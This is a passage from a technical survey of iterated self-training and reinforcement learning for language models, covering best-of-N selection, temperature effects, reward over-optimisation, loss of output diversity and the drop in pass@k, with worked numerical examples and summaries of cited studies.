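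Adding candidates helps less under this rule than under strict best-of-n. The guaranteed gain is proportional to (N − 1)/N, so going from two candidates to an unlimited number at most doubles it. With unlimited candidates, each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r) and rescales, so t rounds multiply it by exp(tr) before rescaling. Ferbach and colleagues point out that the resulting distribution solves KL-regularised reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength 1/t. The number of rounds therefore determines how strongly the loop optimises the reward.

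The researchers also ran the loop for ten rounds on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, generating 50,000 images per round and keeping 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the model came to produce mostly aeroplanes, as the theorem predicts. In another run, they rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became increasingly unequal even though the reward didn't specify a class.

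### Adding reference data

A common safeguard is to mix data from a fixed reference source into every round, such as human-written examples or samples from the starting model. If α is the fraction of reference data, each answer keeps at least α times its reference probability, so selection can't drive it to zero. Fresh reference samples can also restore an answer the loop has lost. If the developers add 20 samples from the original A, B, C model each round, the chance that C appears at least once in ten rounds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

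This works only if the reference stays fixed. In the simulations in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, a population that adopted its own collapsed output as its new reference never recovered what it had lost, no matter what real data it received later. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (2025) similarly proves that, without selection, a model trained only on its own samples eventually produces a single output, and that a continuing supply of fresh data prevents this.

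Ferbach and colleagues proved that a loop with selection and reference data still achieves a higher average of exp(r) than the reference model. They could limit its distance from the reference only when the share of reference data, α, exceeds (N − 1)/N, which is 75% for N = 4 and 98.4% for N = 64. This condition may be much stricter than necessary. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with the confidence reward, two-thirds real data kept the classes roughly balanced while the reward still rose. If each kept image was chosen from 20 candidates, as seems likely from the numbers, the theorem would have required more than 95%.

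Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extended the analysis to curators who disagree and choose inconsistently. They proved that, above the same threshold, the mixed loop converges to a single distribution, whatever model it starts from. For finite N, it is still not known whether the loop always converges below the threshold.

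Zhao and colleagues also found that a loop without reference data converges but is unstable, meaning a small change to the reward can produce a very different final model. For example, two equally rewarded answers can coexist indefinitely in the ideal loop, but if a revised reward model scores one of them 0.001 higher, the other eventually disappears. Above the threshold, reference data ensures that a small change to the reward changes the final model only slightly.

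Yang and colleagues analysed a different kind of mixing, which multiplies powers of the best-of-N distribution and the reference distribution. Their formulas also imply that the same amount of reference data has less effect when N is larger. With equal weights on the two distributions, the loop converges to the distribution that a KL penalty of strength 1/(N − 1) would produce. That strength is 1/3 for N = 4 and 1/63 for N = 64.

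Curators may also be hostile. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, considered a company that pays some of a rival's users to pick bad outputs. The effect depends on the covariance between the true reward and the reward that the hostile users follow, measured over the current model's outputs. If the covariance is positive, the loop still improves the true reward, but if it is negative, the true reward may oscillate or fall. Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data isn't a sufficient defence, since their guarantee of doing better than the real data fails when the covariance is negative.

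### How temperature compounds

Temperature also changes the proportions in every round. It is simplest to analyse when applied to whole outputs, replacing each output's probability p with p^(1/T) and rescaling. If the developers train the model on these samples and sample it again at the same T, the exponents multiply, so M rounds at temperature T are equivalent to one round at temperature T^M. Five rounds at 0.7 are equivalent to one at 0.17, and five at 1.2 to one at 2.49.

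If two equally correct approaches start with shares of 60% and 40%, the more common one rises to 64%, 70%, 77%, 84% and 92% over five rounds at T = 0.7. At T = 1.2 it falls to 54% over the same five rounds, and at T = 1 the shares don't change. The probability that two random answers differ falls from 48% to 15% at T = 0.7, a much larger loss than drift caused with 25 kept answers. An approach that starts at 1% against a single alternative drops to 0.14% after one round at T = 0.7 and below 0.01% after two.

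Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, proved that cooling whole outputs is equivalent to KL-regularised reinforcement learning in which the reward is the log-probability that the model already gives to an output. Cooling is therefore a second form of selection, which favours the answers the model already finds likely, and it can work against the verifier. The table shows C's share in the earlier example when the developers cool the whole-output distribution before each best-of-N step:

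| Round | N = 4, T = 1 | N = 4, T = 0.7 | N = 8, T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 0.62% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 14.9% | 0.33% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 47.4% | 0.14% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 92.4% | 0.04% | 6.5% |

With four candidates at T = 0.7, the best answer, C, disappears even without sampling error, and after four rounds the model gives B 94% of the time. Cooling cuts C's share by a factor of 6.4 in the first round, while best-of-4 can raise it by a factor of at most 4. Eight candidates are enough to make C's share grow instead, and it passes 50% in the sixth round. So with cooling, the number of candidates can affect which answer becomes dominant, as well as how quickly.

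Real samplers apply the temperature to each token. If a single token decides between the approaches and the rest of each answer is fixed, the numbers above still hold. Otherwise the numbers can differ greatly, because per-token sampling rescales the probabilities at every step, while whole-output cooling does so once. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two methods agree only if the per-step scaling factors multiply to the same number for every output.

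Suppose one token opens approach X with probability 0.6 and another opens Y with probability 0.4. After the first token, X has ten equally likely wordings and Y has only one. At T = 0.7, per-token cooling raises the probability of X to 64%, because only the opening tokens' probabilities affect the choice between X and Y. Whole-output cooling acts on the probabilities of complete texts. Each wording of X has a probability of 0.06, against 0.4 for Y's single text, so X falls to 40%. After five rounds, the probability of X is 92% under per-token cooling and about 0.01% under whole-output cooling.

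Tomihari and Sato give a general formula for this gap, in which whole-output cooling penalises a token more when its possible continuations are more spread out. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, likewise observed that whole-output cooling favours tokens with a few likely continuations, whereas a low per-token temperature favours those with many unlikely ones. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) notes that the gap disappears at the last token of an answer because no continuations remain.

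Per-token cooling can also reduce the share of the more common approach. If three different tokens each open approach X with probability 0.2, and one token opens approach Y with probability 0.4, sampling at T = 0.7 lowers X's share from 60% to 53% after one round and to 5% after five. A developer therefore can't predict from the two shares alone which one a low temperature will increase.

### Why repeated selection exploits errors in the reward

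So far C has been both the best answer and the one with the highest reward. Now suppose the model also gives a flawed answer, D, once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores it above C. D's share comes out of A's. At T = 1 with N = 4, the ideal loop runs as follows:

| Round | Equivalent N | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 47.1% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 256 | 90.0% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 90.3% | 9.7% |
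| 6 | 4,096 | 66.4% | 33.6% |
| 7 | 16,384 | 19.4% | 80.6% |

The average reward rises in every round, but the model gets worse after the fifth. This is over-optimisation, in which a model keeps improving on an imperfect reward while its true quality declines. A single best-of-4 round would select D only about four times in 10,000, so a test of one round would probably miss the problem.

The same effect weakens the guarantee that a reward model's measured accuracy provides. Let ε be its root-mean-square error on answers from the starting model. Best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely, so the mean squared error on the selected answers is at most Nε² after one round and N^M ε² after M rounds. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.05, the upper bound on the average error is 0.1 after one round of best-of-4 and 0.8 after four. Whether a real loop gets near these worst cases depends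 on whether the errors are concentrated among answers that the reward model scores highly, as with D.

Finite sampling gives some accidental protection, because a first round of 100 draws misses D 99% of the time, for the same reason that it often misses C. This protection weakens if the same flaw can raise the reward on many prompts. With four draws on each of 10,000 prompts, a flaw that occurs once in 10,000 answers will appear about four times, and training on those answers may make it more common across all prompts.

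Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that soft best-of-N can reduce over-optimisation in a single round, especially when the reward model is poor. This method picks a candidate at random, with higher probabilities for those with higher estimated reward. The curator in Ferbach and colleagues' model also selects this way, but over unlimited rounds their loop still converges to the answers with the highest estimated reward. Soft selection therefore only delays the problem unless developers stop early or add reference data.

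Retraining the reward model on the current model's outputs deals with the cause more directly. The reward model's error then has to be small on the current model's answers, so the next round can multiply the mean squared error by at most N, without compounding increases from earlier rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested such retraining with reinforcement learning instead of best-of-n. They trained a 410-million-parameter language model, with a much larger reward model standing in for human judges. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, and training each new reward model on the preference data from all earlier rounds worked best. For most methods the gains faded after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

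## Does output diversity fall from one round of self-training to the next?

Output diversity falls in most of the runs where researchers measured it, though not always from the first round and not on every measure. In theory, it can either hold steady or fall, because an ideal loop preserves the mix of correct approaches, but finite samples and a low temperature can gradually eliminate the rarer ones. The measured result also depends on what researchers count as different.

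### Wording, meaning and approach

In the pencil problem, two solutions that calculate 3 × 4 − 2 take the same approach even if their wording differs, while a solution that calculates 4 + 4 + 2 takes a different one.

Researchers measure variety in wording by counting distinct n-grams, the different runs of n consecutive words, usually as a share of all n-grams. To measure variety in meaning, they use a model such as Sentence-BERT to turn each answer into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings get similar vectors. Diversity is one minus the average similarity between pairs. To measure variety in approach, they extract the calculations from each solution and count the different equations or sequences of equations.

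These measures can move in opposite directions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 16 answers per prompt from successive versions of a model during post-training. On a creative writing task, a measure of distinct wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the Sentence-BERT measure fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the stories became more alike even as their wording grew more varied. Counting phrases can therefore miss a collapse in the diversity of meaning. Much of the loss came from training on teacher models' outputs, so the result isn't evidence about self-training.

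Variety of approach matters most for discovery, because rewording a flawed plan doesn't fix it. After one round of training on four independent samples per problem, Gurung and colleagues' model solved 19.8% of hard programming problems within 64 attempts (pass@64), down from 21.9%, although its pass@1 rose from 0.5% to 0.7%. Training on the planned approaches described earlier raised pass@64 to about 30%.

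Rising accuracy can also distort a diversity score. Wrong answers usually differ from one another more than correct ones do, so a pool of all answers becomes less varied as the model improves. Scoring correct answers separately avoids this but creates another bias. When more of a fixed number of samples are correct, a smaller share of the correct answers is distinct, even if the model's mix of approaches hasn't changed. In the earlier example of four approaches, the number of distinct approaches averages 21% of the number of correct answers when there are eight, but only 5% when there are 64. An average over pairs, like the Sentence-BERT measure, doesn't have this bias.

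### Two results that seem to conflict

Havrilla and colleagues tracked diversity through expert iteration on GSM8K and SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems. They used Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, initially prompted with only two worked examples, and drew 96 candidates per question at T = 1.0. They counted distinct solutions in two ways, first treating solutions as different if their texts differed at all, and then only if their sequences of calculations differed.

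The variety of texts and the variety of calculations both rose over the first two rounds. After that, the variety of calculations levelled off and in some cases slipped, while the larger model's texts kept becoming more varied. By the fourth round nearly every sample from that model was a unique text, but its variety of calculations had peaked in the second round, so the later rounds were adding new wording to the same approaches.

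Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, found that output diversity fell steadily from round to round. They trained Mistral-7B on human-written solutions, then ran several rounds of self-training on commonsense, mathematics and programming tasks, sampling 50 candidates per problem at temperature 0.75 and top-p 0.95. They compared repeated fine-tuning on correct answers, repeated DPO, and a loop that alternated between the two. Distinct n-grams, Sentence-BERT diversity and, for mathematics, distinct equations all fell with each method, although DPO preserved slightly more variety of meaning than fine-tuning.

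Diversity fell among both correct and wrong answers. The counting bias could explain part of the fall in distinct equations among correct answers, since accuracy was rising. It can't explain the fall in the Sentence-BERT measure, and it should have raised the score for wrong answers as they became fewer.

The starting models may account for much of the disagreement. Havrilla and colleagues started with models that answered only 3% to 6% of questions correctly, so the first rounds were teaching them to solve the problems at all. Diversity rose fastest in the same rounds as accuracy. Wu and colleagues used Mistral-7B, which had already learned the task from human solutions, and that kind of training can itself reduce the diversity of a model's solutions. In a separate test, Havrilla and colleagues found that a Llama-2 model produced 3.7 distinct correct solutions per training question after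 two passes through the human data, but 2.9 after four. Wu and colleagues may therefore have begun measuring at about the stage where diversity stopped rising in the other experiment.

The training procedures differed too. Wu and colleagues continued training the latest model on its own new samples, which they drew at a lower temperature, whereas Havrilla and colleagues restarted from the base model each round and kept data from earlier rounds. Any of these differences could have affected diversity, and comparing the two experiments doesn't show which ones did.

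Wu and colleagues also looked at the test problems that a later model solved with greedy decoding and the first fine-tuned model didn't. The first model could solve nearly all of them when given up to 64 attempts. Most of the improvement therefore came from raising the probability of solutions the model could already produce, and there was little sign that the later model had discovered new ones.

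### How an unreliable verifier removes correct answers

A narrower model may also lose the ability to solve some problems, depending on the verifier. In *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), Qwen-1.5-7B answered GSM8K questions at T = 0.7, with 128 candidates per question. The model then judged each of its own answers correct or incorrect and was trained on the ones it accepted. Over several rounds, pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k.

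Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other verifiers. The same decline at large k occurred with a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family, but not with an answer key. Because only the verifier changed, this is good evidence that verification errors caused the decline. They think the model converges on wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

A small example shows how pass@1 can rise at the same time. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 60% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, and each question has one common wrong answer. The verifier is biased towards whatever the model usually says, accepting the more common answer 90% of the time and the less common one 45% of the time. In the ideal loop, each round then doubles the odds of the more common answer:

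| | Correct on easy question | Correct on hard question | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 10% | 35% | 99.9% |
| After three rounds | 92% | 1.4% | 47% | 79% |

An answer key would reject every wrong answer and bring both questions to 100%.

Wu and colleagues also used answer keys but saw diversity fall. The two findings are compatible because pass@k counts a problem as solved whether the model can produce one correct approach or ten, so a model can lose most of its correct approaches without its score changing. GSM8K is also a weak test of coverage, since models of this size solve nearly all of its problems when given many attempts.

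### More candidates can mean less diversity

Qin, Liu and Liu (2025), in *DIVE*, tested the candidate count directly. They started with Mistral-7B fine-tuned on human solutions and ran six rounds of preference training at T = 0.7, with either 10 or 50 candidates per question. They used an answer key to sort the candidates into correct and incorrect, and in each round they used at most five correct-incorrect pairs per question.

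In this plain loop, diversity fell from round to round, and it fell further with 50 candidates than with 10. The researchers then changed how they chose the training pairs. Their modified method keeps candidates from all earlier rounds, discards extreme outliers, and repeatedly adds whichever answer most increases the variety of the selected set. The table gives results from each run's best round, with distinct n-grams measured among correct answers:

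| Dataset and method | Distinct n-grams, N = 10 | Distinct n-grams, N = 50 | Pass@50, N = 10 | Pass@50, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, plain | 0.345 | 0.309 | 97.6% | 97.5% |
| GSM8K, modified | 0.397 | 0.448 | 97.5% | 97.2% |
| MATH, plain | 0.647 | 0.612 | 58.0% | 60.6% |
| MATH, modified | 0.665 | 0.692 | 61.0% | 58.6% |

With the modified selection, 50 candidates gave more diversity than 10, so the effect of N depended on how the researchers used the extra candidates. The Sentence-BERT measure showed the same pattern. But greater diversity didn't reliably mean the model could solve more problems. On MATH with 50 candidates, the modified method produced much more varied answers than the plain loop but had a slightly lower pass@50.

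A larger pool reduced diversity in the plain loop even though the limit on training pairs per question stayed the same, possibly because every pair needs a wrong answer. If the model gets a question right 95% of the time, 10 candidates include a wrong answer 40% of the time, while 50 include one 92% of the time. A larger pool therefore brings more easy questions into training, and Qin and colleagues found that diversity among correct answers fell most on these, by 43.8% on the easiest questions compared with 19.7% on the hardest. More usable pairs also mean more training in total. The experiment didn't hold the amount of training fixed, so it shows that a larger pool increased the loss of diversity in this procedure, but not why.

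In one comparison on GSM8K, keeping old candidates gave more diversity than drawing a new pool each round, and it took fewer samples. The pool grew from 10 candidates per question in the first round to 60 in the sixth. Saving earlier candidates took 60 samples per question over the whole run, while redrawing the pool took 210. Once a model has stopped using an approach, it is unlikely to produce it again, even in a much larger sample.

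### When the model also writes the questions

In self-play, a model generates its own training questions, so the range of questions can shrink as well as the range of answers. R-Zero, a method from 2025, trains two copies of a model, a Challenger and a Solver. The Challenger is rewarded for writing questions on which the Solver's answers are split, and the Solver then trains on those questions. R-Zero has no answer key, so it uses the Solver's most common answer as the label. It also penalizes the Challenger for writing similarly worded questions in the same batch.

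In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. Its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell back to 42.9. Their own version, R-Diverse, kept improving and reached 52.6. On an 8-billion-parameter model, R-Zero declined much less, from a peak of about 54.7 to 53.1, while R-Diverse reached 56.5.

The penalty in R-Zero did not prevent repetition. The wording of questions within a batch became more varied, but the share of new questions that GPT-4o judged to be duplicates of earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%. A problem about chickens and rabbits, for example, can require the same algebra as one about cars and motorcycles. R-Diverse compares each new question with a memory of questions from all earlier rounds, based on short programs that solve them rather than on their wording. Its duplicate rate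 fell from 59% to 53%. GPT-4o was instructed to choose "duplicate" when in doubt, so the trends are more informative than the percentages.

The final score dropped to 49.6 when Li and colleagues removed the memory component, and to 50.5 when they removed the program-based comparison instead. Either part alone therefore seems to have prevented most of the collapse. Their method and R-Zero both used the Solver's majority answer as the label, so unreliable labels alone can't explain why only R-Zero collapsed, though repeated questions may have made label errors more harmful.

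*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) reports a similar narrowing in a model that wrote templates for generating its own training data. The model proposed five templates each round. Their average text similarity rose from 0.79 in the first round to about 0.92 from the third round onwards, and the similarity of the training settings they specified rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

### Which experiments test N and T

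In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) tested temperature directly by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on its own text for nine rounds without a verifier. He varied the training temperature between runs, using five random seeds for each temperature, but measured every model with the same sampler. The differences therefore reflect what the models had learned and not how he sampled them for evaluation.

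Training without truncation lowered every measure of word diversity at T = 0.7 and raised every measure at T = 1.25. Between those temperatures, the most common word became less dominant above about 0.93, but the number of different words increased only above about 1.04. At T = 1, the model lost rare words but used the remaining ones more evenly. After nine rounds, samples of 13,000 words contained 24% fewer different words, yet the chance that two randomly chosen words matched had fallen by almost half.

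Diversity measurements on short passages were particularly misleading. At T = 1, the share of different words within a 100-word window rose from 0.746 to 0.841, while the total vocabulary in longer texts of equal length shrank by 43%. Srivastava also found that neither a rise nor a fall in any single diversity measure reliably identified models that had become worse at predicting human writing.

This experiment shows that training temperature can change the direction of diversity over several rounds, but it concerns words and not approaches to a problem. Most of the other multi-round studies changed neither setting while measuring diversity:

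| Study | N | Training T | What the researchers varied while tracking diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Havrilla and colleagues | 96 | 1.0 | Model size |
| Wu and colleagues | 50 | 0.75 | Training method |
| Song and colleagues | 128 | 0.7 | Verifier |
| Qin and colleagues | 10 or 50 | 0.7 | N and the selection of pairs |
| Li and colleagues | 4 for the Challenger, 5 for the Solver | 1.0 | Penalties on repeated questions and reuse of old ones |
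| Srivastava | No selection among candidates | 0.7 to 1.25 and above | T and top-p |

A decline in diversity at fixed settings could have been caused by the settings, the training method or the verifier. Some of these researchers tried other values but did not track diversity across rounds. When Havrilla and colleagues reduced N from 96 to 4, the model needed more rounds and ended a few percentage points less accurate, but they reported only accuracy for that comparison. Song and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0 in a single round. Selecting the answers that the model accepted raised accuracy less at 0.5, which they attributed to less varied candidates. Gurung and colleagues varied both N and T on programming problems, also for one round.

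## Does reinforcement learning lower pass@k?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually raises pass@1. In several runs it also lowered pass@k once k reached the tens or hundreds, so the trained model solved fewer problems than the starting model when both had many attempts. Reported losses range from less than one percentage point to about ten, and some runs show no loss.

### The crossing curves

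Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) began the debate in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by asking whether RLVR gives a model new reasoning abilities. They compared publicly released RLVR models with the models they were trained from. For mathematics, they used three sizes of Qwen2.5 and an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, along with versions of these models that other researchers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. The starting and trained models received the same prompts, without worked examples, at T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with up to 16,384 tokens per answer.

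The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but their pass@k rose more slowly as k increased, and the base models overtook them on all six mathematics benchmarks. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. Results were similar for programming and visual mathematics. In a training run done for the study, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 gradually fell.

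Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model find solutions faster but doesn't add any that the base model couldn't already find. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The base model also gave fairly high probabilities to the trained model's answers, although this check covered only two problems.

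Large k gives a model more chances to guess the right answer through faulty reasoning. To check for this, the researchers read the solutions to GSM8K problems that a model answered correctly less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the base model's advantage, at least on this benchmark.

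The researchers also raised the trained model's evaluation temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy alone didn't explain the loss. A model trained instead on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 had higher pass@k than its base model at every k tested. Training on a stronger model's solutions can supply ones the smaller model would never sample.

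### How pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises the success rate on A to 80% and lowers the rate on B to 0.01%. The average over the two problems is then:

| k | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 40.0% |
| 4 | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| 16 | 63.6% | 50.1% |
| 64 | 86.3% | 50.3% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 51.3% |

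The curves cross between k = 6 and k = 7. At k = 1, the gain of 50 points on A outweighs the loss of 2 points on B. With 256 attempts, either model is practically certain to solve A, so the difference comes from B, where training has lowered the chance of success from 99% to 2.5%.

The reward doesn't favour this outcome, since a correct answer to B earns as much as one to A. Any explanation of the crossing has to include why training lowers the success rate on B.

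### Problems that the base model rarely solves

In theory, reinforcement learning with exact expected rewards and a KL penalty makes a correct answer more probable, however rare it is. Zhou therefore attributes the drop in pass@k to finite sampling. While groups of eight samples keep missing a rare solution, updates from other problems concentrate the model's probability on fewer answers. The solution can become too rare to find before training reinforces it.

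If this is right, the losses should occur on what Zhou calls boundary problems, which the base model solves in fewer than 10% of attempts but has a better than 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. This corresponds to per-attempt success rates between about 0.2% and 10%.

Zhou tested the idea with per-problem base anchoring. The method draws eight answers to each problem from a frozen copy of the base model, and repeats this every 100 updates. If at least one answer is correct, the problem receives the usual GRPO update. If all eight are wrong, it receives only a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. About 70% of the problems fell into the second category. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, with three random seeds for each method:

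| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 39.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 49.6% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with anchoring | 29.0% | 58.0% | 73.0% |

The fall from 69.1% to 68.3% is about as large as the variation between seeds, so it is weak evidence that GRPO lowered pass@256 overall. The evidence for a difference between the two trained models is much stronger, since anchoring added 4.6 to 4.8 points in every seed.

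In a separate diagnostic study of 3,000 problems, GRPO lowered pass@256 on boundary problems by 39 points, while the anchored model gained about 2. GRPO failed on 654 boundary problems that the base model had solved, compared with 91 for the anchored model. Another table in the same paper lists only 201 lost problems for GRPO across all difficulty levels, which is hard to reconcile with these counts, so it is clearer that anchoring helped than how many problems it saved.

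Zhou also tried simpler alternatives, with one run each. A KL penalty on every problem raised pass@256 to 70.3% but lowered pass@1 to 23.8%. Anchoring a random 70% of problems gave a pass@256 of 69.7% and a pass@1 of 22.4%, so the choice of problems mattered. Stopping GRPO after 300 updates instead of 1,000 raised pass@256 from 68.4% to 70.2% and left pass@1 unchanged at 25.0%.

### Training after the gains have stopped

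In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that most RLVR updates have this defect. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

For k = 256, the rate at which pass@k rises with p, the probability that a single sample is correct, is about 198 at p = 0.001 but only 4 × 10⁻¹³ at p = 1/8. Improving on a problem that the model already solves once in eight attempts therefore adds almost nothing to pass@256. Further updates on that problem can still concentrate the model on the solutions it samples most often.

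The researchers run eight rollouts per problem and treat a single success as a sign that the problem has reached this stage. That is usually reasonable, but the evidence is weak, because a model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem will also occasionally solve it once in eight tries.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 epochs (passes through the training problems). Between the fifth and twentieth epochs, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks, Minerva and OlympiadBench, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The base model's pass@256 was 79.7%, so about half of the decline had already happened by the fifth epoch, while pass@1 was still improving, and stopping there would have reduced the decline but not prevented it.

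The most direct test trained only on problems that the model had solved a given number of times in eight rollouts. Training on problems where all eight rollouts failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and the drop grew with the number of successes. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so it could not have learned from groups where every answer was wrong. This experiment instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 and did not subtract the average. Training therefore made the sampled wrong answers less probable, which left more probability for other answers.

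Based on this result, Chen and colleagues designed a method that gives most of the weight to problems the model has not yet solved and ignores those it already solves reliably. The trained model's pass@256 equalled or slightly exceeded the base model's on three benchmarks. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30. Pass@1 improved on all four benchmarks, though on OlympiadBench it rose less than with GRPO.

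They also found that ordinary RLVR made some problems solvable that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. More problems became unsolvable over the same period, so the average fell. Some of these changes will occur by chance, since a problem with a success rate of 0.1% goes unsolved in 256 attempts 77% of the time. Even so, a lower average doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new.

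One of Zhou's results doesn't fit the overtraining explanation. When Zhou removed the problems that the base model had failed eight times and trained on the rest, pass@256 was 70.5%, slightly above the base model's 69.1%. According to Chen and colleagues, training on the remaining problems should have done the most harm. Zhou ran this comparison only once, and the two projects used different models, benchmarks and reward formulas. Zhou and Chen's team both found that it helps to treat hard and easy problems differently, but they disagree about which ones lower pass@k.

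### A theorem about shared strategies

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, derives conditions under which a loss is unavoidable. The model in the theorem chooses from a fixed list of strategies that all problems share. It picks strategy j with probability wⱼ, and that strategy solves problem x with probability qₓⱼ, so the success rate on the problem is

pₓ = Σⱼ wⱼ qₓⱼ

Training multiplies each strategy's probability by exp(τfⱼ) and rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1, where fⱼ is the strategy's average success over all problems and τ measures how long training has lasted. Training therefore shifts probability from strategies that work on few problems to those that work on many.

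Suppose a model can solve eight of ten problems only with algebra and the other two only by working backwards, and the right method always succeeds. If the model uses algebra 90% of the time and works backwards otherwise, its pass@1 is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. Training that raises algebra's share to 99% increases pass@1 to 79.4%. But it also cuts the success rate on the last two problems from 10% to 1%, so pass@64 over all ten drops from almost 100% to 89%.

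The example satisfies both of the theorem's assumptions. One of them, exclusive specialisation, is that each strategy is the only one that can solve some group of problems. Any update that raises pass@1 must then lower the success rate on at least one problem, because some strategy loses probability and no other can solve its group. It isn't enough for each strategy to be the best on some problem, because a versatile second-best strategy could then make up for the loss without any success rate falling.

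A lower success rate on an easy problem does not necessarily affect pass@k at large k. To guarantee a crossing, Liu also assumes fine coverage, meaning that only strategies with an average success rate below the starting pass@1 can solve the problems the model initially finds hardest. Training then makes the model use all of those strategies less often, so the base model must have the higher pass@k once k is large enough. If a generally successful strategy also works on the hardest problems, a crossing may not occur.

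Liu also proves that under exclusive specialisation, an update can't raise pass@1 without lowering the success rate on at least one problem. Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen what a model can solve. This conclusion depends heavily on the setup, which fixes the list of strategies and how well each one works. If training also makes the model better at carrying out a strategy, the success rate on a problem can rise even as the model uses that strategy less.

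Liu applied the theory to Zhou's published results rather than training a language model. GRPO's curve crosses the base model's once, as predicted, but the anchored model stays ahead of the base model at every measured k. Liu suggests that the anchored model's crossing lies beyond k = 256, which can't be checked because the measurements stop there. The theory is more useful for showing what must happen for a success rate to fall. It includes a proof that no problem's success rate would fall if each problem had its own parameters and training followed the exact gradient. This agrees with Zhou's view that updates from other problems cause the drop.

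### Solutions lost at the first step

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, looked for the point in a solution where the loss occurs. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program can list every valid solution, so Zhou and Li knew exactly which ones a model had stopped producing. They grouped solutions by their opening, the first number and operation, which is "4 ×" in both examples.

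They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO, and drew 320 answers to each of 150 test puzzles at several checkpoints:

| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Share of valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Pass@256 fell by 21 points after step 50 but still ended higher than in the base model. Fewer than 3% of the base model's answers were in the required format, and the first updates largely corrected this. Whether reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 in this run therefore depends on which earlier checkpoint is used for comparison. In a public GRPO run on the same puzzle, pass@256 fell from 75.0% at step 25 to 62.1% at step 450, while pass@1 rose from 12.1% to 42.9%.

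Training reduced the probability of valid solutions mostly at their beginning. In the PPO run, the average log-probability per token fell by 4.50 before the first operation and by 0.28 after it. The final PPO model was also tested on designated openings that it rarely chose. It completed a valid solution with the designated opening in 1.8% of attempts when it had to generate the opening itself, and in 21.2% when the opening was supplied.

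The clearest evidence comes from 28 openings that the model had used at step 50 but never used in 320 attempts at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied these openings, the step-275 model completed 52.9% of its attempts successfully, compared with 47.5% for the step-50 model. The later model could still carry out these solutions at least about as well as before, but it no longer started them on its own. Liu's theorem does not account for this kind of improvement in execution.

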